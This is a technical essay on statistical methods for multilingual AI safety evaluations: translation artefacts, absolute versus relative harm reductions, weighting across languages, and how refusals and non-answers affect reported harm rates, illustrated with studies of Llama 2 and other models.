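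They tested their choice of anchors on simulated data in which half of the prompts behaved differently across languages. Only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty when equal numbers of the affected prompts were harder and easier, but 60% were faulty when all of them were harder, which is worse than picking at random. The method is good at finding exceptions, but if a translator had softened most of a set in the same way, much of the effect would end up in γ, as though the language itself had caused it.

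### What the method found

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 16 models from five companies, each at two to four sampling settings, for 61 configurations in total. They collected ten responses per prompt from each configuration in all ten languages, about 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 judged them. The harm rate was highest in English in 22 configurations. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Because a model behaves much the same across its settings, the count by model is more informative, and English had the highest rate in 6 of the 16 models. A language with less training data does not always have the higher harm rate, even on translated prompts.

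Translation quality explained little of the variation in τ. Automatic quality scores correlated with τ at about −0.10, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages, and their ratings correlated with τ at only −0.01.

Even so, some of the worst outliers were mistranslations. The raters found 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and noted clear problems in another 66. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme τ, compared with about two expected by chance. The five highest values all came from the prompt about hot-wiring a car, in Swahili, Bengali, Thai, Javanese and Korean. A single English idiom can therefore distort the results in several languages at once.

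Four of the six mistranslations were in Bengali. Across all configurations, the judge labelled 6% to 57% of the responses to each one as unsafe. Even if the translations caused every one of those labels, they would add about 0.4 percentage points to the average Bengali harm rate over 315 prompts. That hardly matters for a model with a rate of 12%, but it matters more for the configurations in the study with overall rates between 2% and 3%.

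Other outliers had flawless translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to an American public figure. With so few cases, Zhang and colleagues treat culture as only a plausible cause. A high τ can also reflect the judge, since three judge models disagreed on 17.7% of the 100 most extreme cases and on 9.8% of the others. τ also depends on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with other languages, any two lists of the 100 highest values shared about 55 entries on average. Evaluators should therefore use τ to decide which prompts a native speaker checks first, and should not delete prompts based on τ alone.

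The researchers also tested whether the method could predict which responses were safe in a language left out of its training data. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they left out a random fifth of the data, the method scored 0.939 with τ and 0.887 without it. When they left out a whole language, it scored 0.875 both with and without τ. The term cannot help there, because estimating how a particular prompt behaves in a language requires responses in that language.

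The AUC of 0.875 suggests that prompts that are hard in some languages tend to be hard in others, which supports the use of translated sets. Zhang and colleagues stress that predictors based on language statistics fell to 0.5 in this test. However, using each model's average harm rate scored 0.701, so the improvement over the best simple method was smaller than that comparison implies. They did not test a prompt's average rate in the other languages, which might have scored higher still. AUC also measures only the order of the predictions, so it could be high even if a new language had twice the expected harm rate. Evaluators therefore still have to run the test in that language.

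### When one slice contains the other

Even with well-matched prompts, the gap between two slices can be misleading if the slices overlap. They overlap in *AIR-BENCH Live* because its four-language scores include the English responses. The earlier correction for Gemini 2.5 Flash follows from a general formula.

Let E be the English score, O the average score in the other languages, and w the share of English prompts in the full set. The score A on the full set is then

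A = wE + (1 − w)O,

and rearranging gives the gap between English and the other languages:

E − O = (E − A) / (1 − w).

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, w is one quarter, so the published difference of 0.12 becomes 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16, and the average outside English is 0.49. Since the published scores have only two decimals, the true gap could be from about 0.15 to 0.17. The calculation does not give separate scores for Spanish, Japanese or Portuguese, and one of them could be far below 0.49.

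Comparing the English rate with the overall rate understates the gap between English and the other languages, and the distortion grows with the share of English prompts. In a test with 900 English prompts and 100 Swahili ones, a difference of one percentage point between the English rate and the overall rate means a gap of ten points between English and Swahili. Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing a separate rate for each language with its denominator.

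### Reporting two slices

Zhang and colleagues call for a benchmark with native prompts that are also comparable across languages, and note that no existing dataset fully meets their criteria. Until one does, an evaluator can report results separately for a paired translated slice and a native slice.

For the translated slice, the evaluator uses the same requests in every language and has native speakers check each version. If a translation fails in one language and nobody can fix it, the evaluator should remove that request from every language. The evaluator should also report how many requests drew a harmful answer only in English, only in L, and in both. This slice supports claims about the language gap in one model, and about whether a mitigation reduced harmful answers as much in L as in English on the same requests. It does not measure how often people who write in L receive harmful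 answers to their own requests.

Speakers of L write the prompts for the native slice and label their topic and severity. For the reasons above, this slice gives weak evidence of a gap with English. But it is well suited to testing a mitigation within L, because the developer can send the same prompts before and after the change and doesn't need to match two languages. The result reflects real use to the extent that the prompts represent what people ask.

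Suppose the 200 prompts in the earlier Language L example were translations, and the developer also tests 200 native prompts.

| Prompts in Language L | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 80 of 200 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| Native | 60 of 200 (30%) | 54 of 200 (27%) |
| Both together | 140 of 400 (35%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) |

The separate figures show that 24 of the 30 harmful answers that disappeared in L were answers to translated prompts. The mitigation did little for requests that speakers of L wrote themselves, although the combined figures suggest a solid improvement. The native baseline may be lower only because the native prompts are milder, so it does not mean that local requests are safer.

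A developer with more money could also translate the native prompts into English. This creates a second paired slice, built around local concerns, in which any awkward phrasing is in the English prompts. If L has the higher harm rate in both paired slices, poor translation into L probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

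## Absolute and relative reductions

In the Language L example, the harm rate fell from 8% to 2% in English and from 40% to 28% in L. Researchers commonly express such a fall in four ways.

### Four measures of one change

Let b be the baseline rate in a language and n the new rate. The absolute reduction is b − n, in percentage points. The relative reduction divides this by the baseline rate:

(b − n) / b

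The relative reduction is the share of the earlier harm rate that the mitigation removed. The rate ratio n / b is the share that remains, so a relative reduction of 75% means a rate ratio of 0.25.

The odds ratio takes one more step. The odds of a harmful response are the harm rate divided by the rate of all other responses. At a harm rate of 40%, there are 40 harmful responses for every 60 others, so the odds are 0.67. The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old odds:

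[n / (1 − n)] / [b / (1 − b)]

| | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 8% | 40% |
| New rate | 2% | 28% |
| Absolute reduction | 6 points | 12 points |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 30% |
| Rate ratio | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Odds ratio | 0.235 | 0.583 |

L improved twice as much in percentage points, but English did better on the other three measures. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare treatments. They call the rate ratio a risk ratio and the change in percentage points a risk difference. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) shows that the risk ratio, the risk difference and the odds ratio can rank the same treatments very differently.

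The language gap has the same ambiguity. The mitigation reduced the gap by about a fifth when measured as a difference (from 32 points to 26), but nearly tripled it when measured as a ratio (from 5 to 14).

### When the rankings disagree

The absolute reduction equals the baseline rate multiplied by the relative reduction. Let b_E and b_L be the baseline rates in English and L, with b_L the higher, and let r_E and r_L be the relative reductions. Assume the harm rate fell in both languages.

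English has the larger relative reduction if r_E / r_L is greater than 1. L has the larger absolute reduction if b_L × r_L is greater than b_E × r_E. Dividing both sides by b_E × r_L turns this into r_E / r_L < b_L / b_E. The two rankings therefore disagree exactly when

1 < r_E / r_L < b_L / b_E.

In the example, r_E / r_L is 75 / 30 = 2.5 and b_L / b_E is 40 / 8 = 5, so the condition holds. The next table keeps the English result fixed and varies the new rate in L.

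| New rate in L | Absolute reduction in L | Relative reduction in L | r_E / r_L | Larger absolute reduction | Larger relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 32 points | 80% | 0.94 | L | L |
| 28% | 12 points | 30% | 2.5 | L | English |
| 36% | 4 points | 10% | 7.5 | English | English |

The further apart two languages' baselines are, the more easily absolute and relative reductions can rank the languages differently. With baselines of 8% in English and 10% in the other language, the rankings conflict only if the relative reduction is larger in English, but by a factor of less than 1.25. Comparisons between English and a low-resource language are more prone to such conflicts because their baselines are often far apart.

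The same condition determines whether the two measures of the language gap, the ratio and the difference, move in opposite directions. The new ratio is the old one multiplied by (1 − r_L) / (1 − r_E), here 5 × 0.70 / 0.25 = 14. It widens whenever English has the larger relative reduction. The new difference is the old one minus the extra points by which L's rate fell, here 32 − (12 − 6) = 26. If L still has the higher rate afterwards, the difference narrows whenever L has the larger absolute reduction. People who disagree about whether the gap has closed are therefore often disagreeing about which language improved more.

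A mitigation can't reduce two different harm rates by both the same proportion and the same number of percentage points. If it halves rates of 8% and 40%, to 4% and 20%, the ratio stays at 5 but the difference shrinks from 32 points to 16. If it instead takes 6 points off each, leaving 2% and 34%, the difference stays at 32 points but the ratio rises from 5 to 17.

### Harmful or safe responses

Relative changes also depend on which outcome the developer counts. For now, we can call every response that is not harmful "safe". The share of safe responses rose from 92% to 98% in English, a relative increase of 6.5%, and from 60% to 72% in L, a relative increase of 20%. L now has the larger relative gain, although the responses are the same. The absolute changes are still 6 and 12 percentage points.

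The relative increase in safe responses is (b − n) / (1 − b). A language with a higher baseline harm rate starts with fewer safe responses, so the same absolute reduction in harm gives a larger relative increase. If that language also has the larger absolute reduction, it must have the larger relative increase in safe responses. It can also have the larger increase when its absolute and relative reductions in harm are both smaller. In the last row of the table above, both reductions were larger in English, but safe responses rose by 6.7% in L and 6.5% in English.

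Comparisons between languages have the same weakness. The ratio of the harm rate in L to that in English rose from 5 to 14, but the ratio of the safe-response rate in English to that in L fell from 1.53 to 1.36. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the refusal rate was half as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (43.9% against 87.9%), while the non-refusal rate was 4.6 times as high.

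In Brazil, poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, according to *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007). But most births had an attendant, so rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. The choice of outcome also changed how the study's 43 low- and middle-income countries ranked. For attendance at birth, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.47, so countries with a large gap on one outcome tended to have a small gap on the other.

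In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and statistician, proposed that if a treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome, researchers should count the people who suffer it, and if the treatment raises the risk, they should count the people who don't. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal argument for this rule, which also works for harm rates.

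Suppose a filter blocks 75% of harmful responses in every language and leaves the rest alone. The harm rate would fall from 8% to 2% in English and from 40% to 10% in L. The rate ratio is 0.25 in both, which correctly shows that the filter works equally well in the two languages. But the number of safe responses would rise by 6.5% in English and by 50% in L, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the filter worked much better in L.

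The argument depends on two assumptions that Huitfeldt and colleagues call strong. The treatment must never cause the outcome it is meant to prevent, and whether it works in a given case must be unrelated to the causes of the baseline risk. Further safety training could break the first assumption by making some responses worse, though a developer can use paired prompts to count how many changed from safe to harmful. A filter could break the second if it missed the same requests that the model fails to recognise as dangerous. The rule is still a good default for mitigations because it measures the harm they are supposed to remove.

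Odds ratios avoid the choice between counting harmful and safe responses. Counting safe responses only inverts the ratios, from 0.235 to 4.26 and from 0.583 to 1.71, so English still shows the larger change. But few people think in odds, and many read an odds ratio as a rate ratio. This mistake matters little when harm rates are low, because the two ratios are close, as with 0.235 and 0.25 for English. They can differ widely when harm rates are high. If the harm rate fell from 80% to 40%, the rate ratio would be 0.5 and the odds ratio 0.17.

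Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. A well-known medical study, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999), examined whether doctors referred patients with chest pain for a heart procedure. It reported an odds ratio of 0.60 for women compared with men, and the same for Black patients compared with white patients. *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), a trade newsletter article, said that women had received 60% of the referrals that men did. But if doctors refer 90% of men, the odds for men are 9 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.60 makes the odds for women 5.4 to 1, which means that doctors refer 84% of women, or 94% of the rate for men. According to Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care*, three researchers saw the television coverage, went back to the data, and published an article on the misunderstandings.

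### Harmful responses averted

The absolute reduction is the right measure of how many harmful responses a mitigation prevents. For every 1,000 prompts like those in the test, the mitigation prevents 60 harmful responses in English and 120 in L. If each prompt costs the same to protect, for example because a second model has to check it, the same money spent in L prevents twice as many harmful responses as in English.

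Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide whom to treat. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood-pressure treatment that cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% in two groups of patients. In the mild-risk group, about 15 people in 1,000 would have had a stroke without treatment, so the treatment prevented about 6 strokes per 1,000. In the moderate-risk group, about 200 in 1,000 would have had a stroke, and the treatment prevented about 80. Doctors had to treat 167 people in the first group to prevent one stroke, but only 13 in the second. The relative reduction was the same in both groups, but a health service with a limited supply would treat the second group first.

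The total number of harms averted depends on both the number averted per 1,000 prompts and how many such prompts people send. Suppose a service receives a million prompts like those in the test, 980,000 in English and 20,000 in L. The mitigation prevents 58,800 harmful responses in English and 2,400 in L, even though it prevents twice as many per 1,000 prompts in L.

The main objection to the absolute reduction is that it cannot exceed the baseline rate. The English rate could have fallen by at most 8 points, so even a mitigation that eliminated every harmful response in English would have ranked below the 12-point reduction in L, which left more than a quarter of the prompts in L with a harmful answer. A developer who judged the mitigation by absolute reductions would rate it more highly for being used where the model's harm rate was highest.

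### The proportional effect

Relative reductions are better suited to that question. The mitigation removed three quarters of the harmful responses in English but less than a third in L. Unlike the blood-pressure treatment, it had a much weaker proportional effect in one group, L, and a developer should want to know why.

Comparing results prompt by prompt may explain why the relative reduction was smaller in L. Suppose that before the mitigation, the model answered 16 requests harmfully in both English and L, and another 64 harmfully only in L. The mitigation fixed 12 of the 16 in English. If it fixed the same 12 in L, it worked just as well on the shared failures, and the other 12 improvements in L came from the 64 requests that failed only there, a success rate of 19%. The developer should then investigate why the model gives harmful answers to these 64 requests in L but not in English.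 If the mitigation fixed only 4 of the shared 16 in L, the mitigation itself would seem to transfer poorly to L. The relative reduction in L is 30% in either case, so only the paired results can distinguish the two explanations.

Some researchers also prefer relative measures because they are easier to apply to other populations. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies a widely used checklist for reporting clinical trials, notes that the risk difference generalises less well because it depends on the baseline risk. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of an earlier version of the checklist, describes relative effects as generally more stable across baselines.

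This tendency has many exceptions. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that not everyone accepts it and that its theoretical support is unclear. Colnet and colleagues conclude that the risk difference is usually easier to carry over to a new population, since it requires adjusting for fewer differences between the populations. But for yes-or-no outcomes, their result holds only for some baselines, because no mitigation can take 12 percentage points off a harm rate of 8%.

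A developer can test the assumption with a second slice. In the previous section's example, the translated prompts in L had a relative reduction of 30% and an absolute reduction of 12 points. The native prompts had a baseline harm rate of 30%. A constant relative reduction would have brought that rate to 21%, and a constant absolute reduction would have brought it to 18%. The actual rate was 27%, so neither reduction was constant across the two slices.

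### Equality between languages

Inequality between L and English can be measured as the difference or the ratio between their rates of harmful responses. After the mitigation, people get 26 more harmful responses per 100 prompts in L than in English, and the rate in L is 14 times the rate in English.

The difference is easier to connect to what happens to users, because it measures the extra harmful responses in L, but it tends to shrink when harm rates fall everywhere. Houweling and colleagues show that both kinds of gap have mathematical ceilings that depend on the overall rate. In the example, the average of the two harm rates fell from 24% to 15%. At that average, the largest possible difference is 30 points, when English has a rate of zero and L has 30%, so the earlier difference of 32 points had to narrow.

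The ratio doesn't shrink in this way, but it can rise even when harm rates fall in both languages. People writing in L received 24 fewer harmful responses on the same 200 prompts, but the ratio almost tripled because the English rate fell by a larger proportion. Ratios don't always grow as an outcome becomes rarer, though some researchers have argued that this is nearly inevitable. Houweling and colleagues found that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had comparatively low child mortality and ratios between poor and rich of only 1.01 and 1.15.

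The pattern in the Language L example occurred in HIV deaths after effective drugs arrived. King, Harper and Young (2012), in *Use of relative and absolute effect measures in reporting health inequalities*, describe how deaths fell sharply in all groups, but by a smaller percentage in some disadvantaged groups, where mortality had been high. Studies that used ratios concluded that the drugs had widened inequality, while studies that used differences concluded that they had narrowed it.

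King and colleagues argue that such a choice can introduce a value judgment without anyone noticing. Relying on ratios alone treats relative equality as the main goal, whatever happens to overall health. Differences have a similar problem. If the harm rate in English went back up from 2% to 4%, the gap with L would narrow from 26 points to 24 and the ratio would fall from 14 to 7. Both measures would improve although nobody was better off. Neither should therefore be reported without the harm rates themselves.

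When harm rates fall in both languages, a fall in the ratio is still a more demanding standard than a fall in the difference. The difference equals the English rate times (ratio − 1), so if the English rate and the ratio both fall, the difference must fall too. But the difference can fall without the ratio falling. With English at 2%, the rate in L would have to drop below 10% to bring the ratio under its original value of 5. A developer who claims to have made a model more equal across languages has a strong case if the ratio fell, and a weaker one if only the difference did.

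### Evidence for reporting both

The choice of measure affects what readers conclude, even when they can see the underlying rates. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 university students graphs of death rates in two invented populations before and after a health programme. In some scenarios, the difference between the two death rates fell while their ratio rose. Looking only at the death rates, about a third of participants thought that inequality had increased. This share was 70% in the group that was then also shown a graph of the ratio, and 25% in the group shown a graph of the difference instead. When the two measures moved in the same direction, the extra graph had no real effect on participants' answers.

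The sample was small and consisted of students, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact figures. Other medical research points in the same direction. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can fit the same drug.

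The CONSORT guidance therefore recommends reporting both an absolute and a relative effect for yes-or-no primary outcomes, because neither gives a complete picture alone. In reviews cited by *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, only 8% to 20% of trials followed this advice. Of the 344 articles on health inequality from 2009 that King and colleagues reviewed, 75% gave only relative measures, 18% only absolute ones and 7% both. Nearly half of the articles with only relative measures did not give the baseline risks needed to calculate the absolute effect.

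The student experiment is a reason to print both the absolute and the relative reduction, even though a reader who has all four harm rates can calculate every measure in this section. The participants had the rates in front of them, and the added graph still changed many of their answers. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of trial reports, suggests that less can be enough, since the rate in each group plus one measure of the effect can arguably convey the full picture. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, which gives advice on measuring inequalities in health care for mothers and children, says researchers should explain what each measure means when the two conflict.

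### Baselines at or near zero

Relative measures become unstable when a harm rate is very low. After the mitigation, the English rate was based on 4 harmful responses out of 200. With 3, the ratio between the languages would have been 18.7 instead of 14, and with 5 it would have been 11.2. The difference would have changed by only half a percentage point in either case. The same instability occurs in health data. *Trends in absolute socioeconomic inequalities in mortality in Sweden and New Zealand* reports very large values of a relative inequality index for Swedish women in the late 1990s, when the estimated death rate at the top of the income scale was close to zero.

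Relative measures are undefined when the baseline is zero. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found no unsafe responses to its 75 prompts in English and up to 8 in other languages. The ratio of any other language to English is therefore undefined for that test, and a relative reduction in English would be too. Evaluators sometimes add a small number to every count to avoid dividing by zero, but the result then depends heavily on the number they add. Comparing 8 unsafe responses with none gives a ratio of 17 if the evaluator adds 0.5 to each count and 9 if the evaluator adds 1.

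Absolute measures can still describe these cases. The gap in that test, for example, was up to 10.7 points. But if the baseline is zero, a reduction of zero points doesn't show whether a mitigation works, and the evaluator needs a harder set of prompts to find out.

A large relative change in a rare outcome may matter little. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% is a 50% reduction, but it prevents only one harmful response per 1,000 prompts. *The impact of alcohol taxation increase on all-cause mortality inequalities in Lithuania* similarly notes that an inequality ratio of 1.8 for a rare cause of death may be less important for public health than a ratio of 1.2 for a common one. For the most severe harms, one response in 1,000 may still be too many, so developers should consider the severity of rare outcomes as well as their number.

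### Averages over languages

Developers who test many languages often want one figure for all of them, but that figure depends on how they average the results. In the example, the two relative reductions, 75% and 30%, have a mean of 52.5%. But the mean harm rate fell from 24% to 15%, a relative reduction of 37.5%.

The second figure is the share of all harmful responses that disappeared. There were 96 before the mitigation, 16 in English and 80 in L, and 60 after it, and 36 / 96 is 37.5%. Most of the original harmful responses were in L, so the result there counts for more. Colnet and colleagues give the general rule: an overall risk ratio is an average of the ratios in each group, weighted by the group's size and its baseline risk. Here the baselines are 8% and 40%, so with equal numbers of prompts English has a weight of 8/48 and L has a weight of 40/48:

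75% × 8/48 + 30% × 40/48 = 12.5% + 25% = 37.5%

Absolute reductions are simpler to average. The mean of 6 and 12 points is 9 points, which is also the fall in the mean harm rate. Odds ratios are the hardest to average, because sometimes no weighted average of the separate ratios equals the overall ratio. If the harm rate falls from 50% to 10% in one language and from 90% to 50% in another, the odds ratio is 0.11 in both. The mean harm rate falls from 70% to 30%, which gives an odds ratio of 0.18, so the overall effect looks weaker than the effect in either language.

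The mean of relative reductions is a reasonable measure of how well the mitigation worked in a typical language, but it is very sensitive to languages with low baselines. Suppose the developer adds a third language, in which the harm rate rises from 1% to 3%. The relative reduction there is −200%, and the mean for the three languages becomes −32%. That would suggest the mitigation made the model less safe, even though the mean harm rate falls by about a third, from 16.3% to 11%. A developer who reports the mean of relative reductions should also report the figures for each language.

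An average also depends on the weight given to each language. Every row of the table uses the same harm rates, and the third row takes its weights from the service described earlier, where 2% of requests are in L.

| Weights | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each language equally | 24% | 15% | 9 points | 37.5% |
| By prompts: 900 in English, 100 in L | 11.2% | 4.6% | 6.6 points | 59% |
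| By use: 98% English, 2% L | 8.6% | 2.5% | 6.1 points | 71% |
| Worst language only | 40% | 28% | 12 points | 30% |

Weighting by prompts is the least defensible choice unless the evaluator chose the number of prompts in each language for a reason. A developer who pooled all 1,000 responses in the second row would report a reduction of 59%, mostly because many of the prompts were in English.

Weighting by use estimates the mitigation's effect across the whole service, which is useful for a developer who wants to prevent as many harmful responses as possible. The weights should be shares of requests like those in the test. Shares of all users may differ from these, because people who write in different languages may use the model for different things. But a language with little use then has almost no effect on the result. If the mitigation had done nothing in L, the overall relative reduction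 would still have been 68%. Poor service may also be the reason for low use in L, and the weighting would then give the developer little reason to improve it.

Weighting languages equally prevents this, but a language with a thousand users then counts as much as one with a hundred million. Health statisticians face the same choice. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* distinguishes measures that weight all population groups equally from those that weight them by size, and says the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis.

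The worst-language figure is the highest harm rate in any language tested. It is useful for checking that no language group faces a rate above some limit. An average can't show this, because low rates in some languages can offset high rates in others. But the worst language may change between tests. If L fell from 40% to 28% while another language fell from 35% to 33%, the worst-language figure would fall 7 points, from 40% to 33%, though neither language's rate fell by that amount. With many languages and few prompts in each, the highest rate is also likely to be partly due to chance.

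### When the mix of languages changes

A change in how much people use each language can reverse the trend in a pooled harm rate. Suppose the service becomes popular with speakers of L after the mitigation, and L's share of requests rises from 2% to 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English harm rate | 8% | 2% |
| Harm rate in L | 40% | 28% |
| Share of requests in L | 2% | 30% |
| Pooled harm rate | 8.6% | 9.8% |

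The pooled harm rate went up even though the model became safer in both languages, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. The pooled rate could also fall while the model became more harmful in every language, if a service lost most of its users in L.

Both pooled rates accurately describe the service. A larger share of its responses is harmful than before, and a company that has to review complaints needs to know that. But the increase is not evidence against the mitigation. To measure the mitigation's effect, the developer can hold the mix fixed, as with prompt categories. With the old mix, the harm rate falls from 8.6% to 2.5%, a 71% reduction. With the new mix, it falls from 17.6% to 9.8%, a 44% reduction. The size of the measured effect depends on the mix, but both mixes correctly show a reduction.

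Summary measures of inequality can change for the same reason. *Monitoring health inequalities when the socio-economic composition changes* simulated a population in which death rates at each level of education stayed the same and only the sizes of the groups changed. One relative index of inequality rose by 31%, an index of absolute inequality hardly changed, and an estimate of the share of deaths linked to inequality fell by 19%. Direct comparisons between two groups stayed the same because they don't depend on group size. Similarly, the harm rates for English and L remain comparable over time even if the share of people using each language changes.

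## Refusals, non-answers and the denominator

The Language L example has so far assumed that every response was a usable answer, which is often untrue in low-resource languages. A model may repeat the prompt, answer a different question or produce gibberish, and these responses rarely contain anything dangerous. A harm rate can therefore be low because the model performs poorly in the language, or because it refuses nearly every request, including harmless ones.

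*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* tested six models with the same 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged a sample of the responses for harm and for signs that the model had understood the prompt. Qwen3 32B gave harmful responses to 1% of the Yoruba prompts, but it understood 8% of them and refused 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful responses to 6%, understood 92% and refused 55%. Qwen3's low harm rate is therefore almost no evidence of how it would respond to a dangerous Yoruba request that it understood.

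### Two harm rates

A non-answer is a response that is incoherent, is off-topic, or shows that the model did not understand the prompt. All other responses are usable. Refusals count as usable because a safe model should clearly refuse a harmful request.

Let N be the number of all responses, U the number of usable ones and H the number of harmful ones. The harm rate over all responses is H / N, and the harm rate over usable responses is H / U. If non-answers are never harmful, then

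H / N = (H / U) × (U / N).

The harm rate over all responses equals the harm rate over usable responses times the share of responses that are usable. If half of a model's usable responses are harmful but only 20% of its responses are usable, its harm rate over all responses is 10%.

The ratio of new to old harm rates over all responses equals the ratio among usable responses times the ratio of new to old usable shares (the share of responses that are usable). If a new version halves the harm rate among usable responses but doubles the usable share, the harm rate over all responses doesn't change. If the usable share stays the same, the relative reduction is the same with either denominator, but the absolute reduction is smaller over all responses.

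In the Language L example, harmful responses fell from 80 to 56 out of 200. Suppose 40 of the original 200 responses were non-answers. The drop of 24 harmful responses could have happened in two ways.

| | Harmful | Usable and harmless | Non-answers | Harm rate, all responses | Harm rate, usable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| After, if the 24 became refusals | 56 | 104 | 40 | 28% | 35% |
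| After, if the 24 became gibberish | 56 | 80 | 64 | 28% | 41% |

The harm rate over all responses is 28% in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell a model that has learned to refuse from one that has partly broken down. The rate over usable responses differs between the two cases, but it falls from 50% to 41% even in the gibberish case, where the model handled no additional requests properly. A reader needs the number of non-answers to see what happened.

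The identity does not hold if some non-answers are harmful. In Yoruba, the annotators found harmful content in 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses but signs of understanding in 8%, so at least 3% of responses were harmful without showing understanding. The model sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and a repeated slur may still count as harmful content. An evaluator who scores harm and understanding separately, as these annotators did, should also report how many responses were both harmful and non-answers.

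### Llama 2 before and after chat training

An older study shows how much the denominator can matter. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. They machine-translated harmful English requests into other languages, translated the responses back into English and used GPT-4 to sort them into three groups. Responses counted as harmful if they engaged with the request and contained harmful content, harmless if they refused because of the request's malicious intent, and irrelevant if they were nonsensical or missed the instruction.

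Shen and colleagues divide harmful responses by the sum of harmful and harmless ones, so their harm rate leaves out irrelevant responses. They report the usable share, the proportion of responses that were relevant, separately as the "following rate".

They compared Meta's base model, which had no instruction training, with its chat version, which had instruction and safety training. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. The first two rows of the table are published averages, and the rest are calculated from the identity.

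| | High-resource, base | High-resource, chat | Low-resource, base | Low-resource, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, usable responses | 77.4% | 35.6% | 80.4% | 57.0% |
| Usable share | 33.0% | 90.8% | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| Harmful, share of all responses | 25.5% | 32.3% | 19.9% | 21.0% |
| Refusals, share of all responses | 7.5% | 58.5% | 4.9% | 15.8% |
| Irrelevant, share of all responses | 67.0% | 9.2% | 75.2% | 63.2% |

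The harm rate fell in both groups of languages among usable responses but rose in both among all responses. After chat training, the low-resource languages have the higher harm rate among usable responses (57.0% against 35.6%) but the lower rate among all responses (21.0% against 32.3%).

Safety training reduced harmful answers from Llama 2 in both language groups, but much more in the high-resource one. Comparing overall harm rates before and after chat training hides this, because the base model was often harmless only because it was incoherent. Two thirds of its responses in high-resource languages were irrelevant. If training had taught the model to follow instructions but left the harm rate among usable responses at 77.4%, about 70% of all responses in these languages would have been harmful, compared with the actual 32%. The same calculation for the low-resource languages gives 30%,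 compared with the actual 21%.

The figures for all responses are approximate because each is a product of two averages. Shen and colleagues averaged the harm rate and the usable share separately over the same five languages, and the product of two averages is not exactly the average of the products. The error is the covariance between the two measures across languages, which can't be larger than the product of their standard deviations. If each measure had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the error in each product would be at most 1 point. Errors of that size couldn't account for the increase of nearly 7 points in the high-resource languages, but they might account for the increase of 1 point in the low-resource languages.

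Shen and colleagues report GPT-4's harm rate among usable responses and the share of responses that were usable for each language, so the harm rate among all responses can be calculated for each language without relying on averages. In nine low-resource languages, 65% to 82% of responses were usable, and 25% to 38% of those were harmful. The denominator changes how some languages rank. Kamba had a higher harm rate than Armenian among usable responses (28% against 26%) but a lower one among all responses (18% against 21%). Across the nine languages, 30% of usable responses and 22% of all responses were harmful. The paper's text gives 35% for usable responses, which doesn't match its table.

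The usable share also depends on the translation software. If it garbled a prompt, even a fluent model could not have given a relevant response, and if it garbled a sensible response, GPT-4 may have labelled that response irrelevant. Translation errors may therefore account for some of the 63% of irrelevant responses in low-resource languages.

### Errors in the reported reductions

Shen and colleagues also trained Llama 2 themselves on safety data that they had translated into all ten languages. They trained one version on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and trained another further using a model of human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The January 2024 preprint gives the reductions in harm rate for both versions and for Meta's chat model, but its figures for high-resource languages are wrong. They match the result of subtracting each harm rate from 80.4%,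 the low-resource baseline, instead of 77.4%, the high-resource baseline.

| Training | High-resource, as printed | High-resource, corrected | High-resource, relative | Low-resource | Low-resource, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.0 points | 20.0 points | 26% | 9.8 points | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.4 points | 11.4 points | 15% | 2.4 points | 3% |
| Meta's chat training | 44.8 points | 41.8 points | 54% | 23.4 points | 29% |

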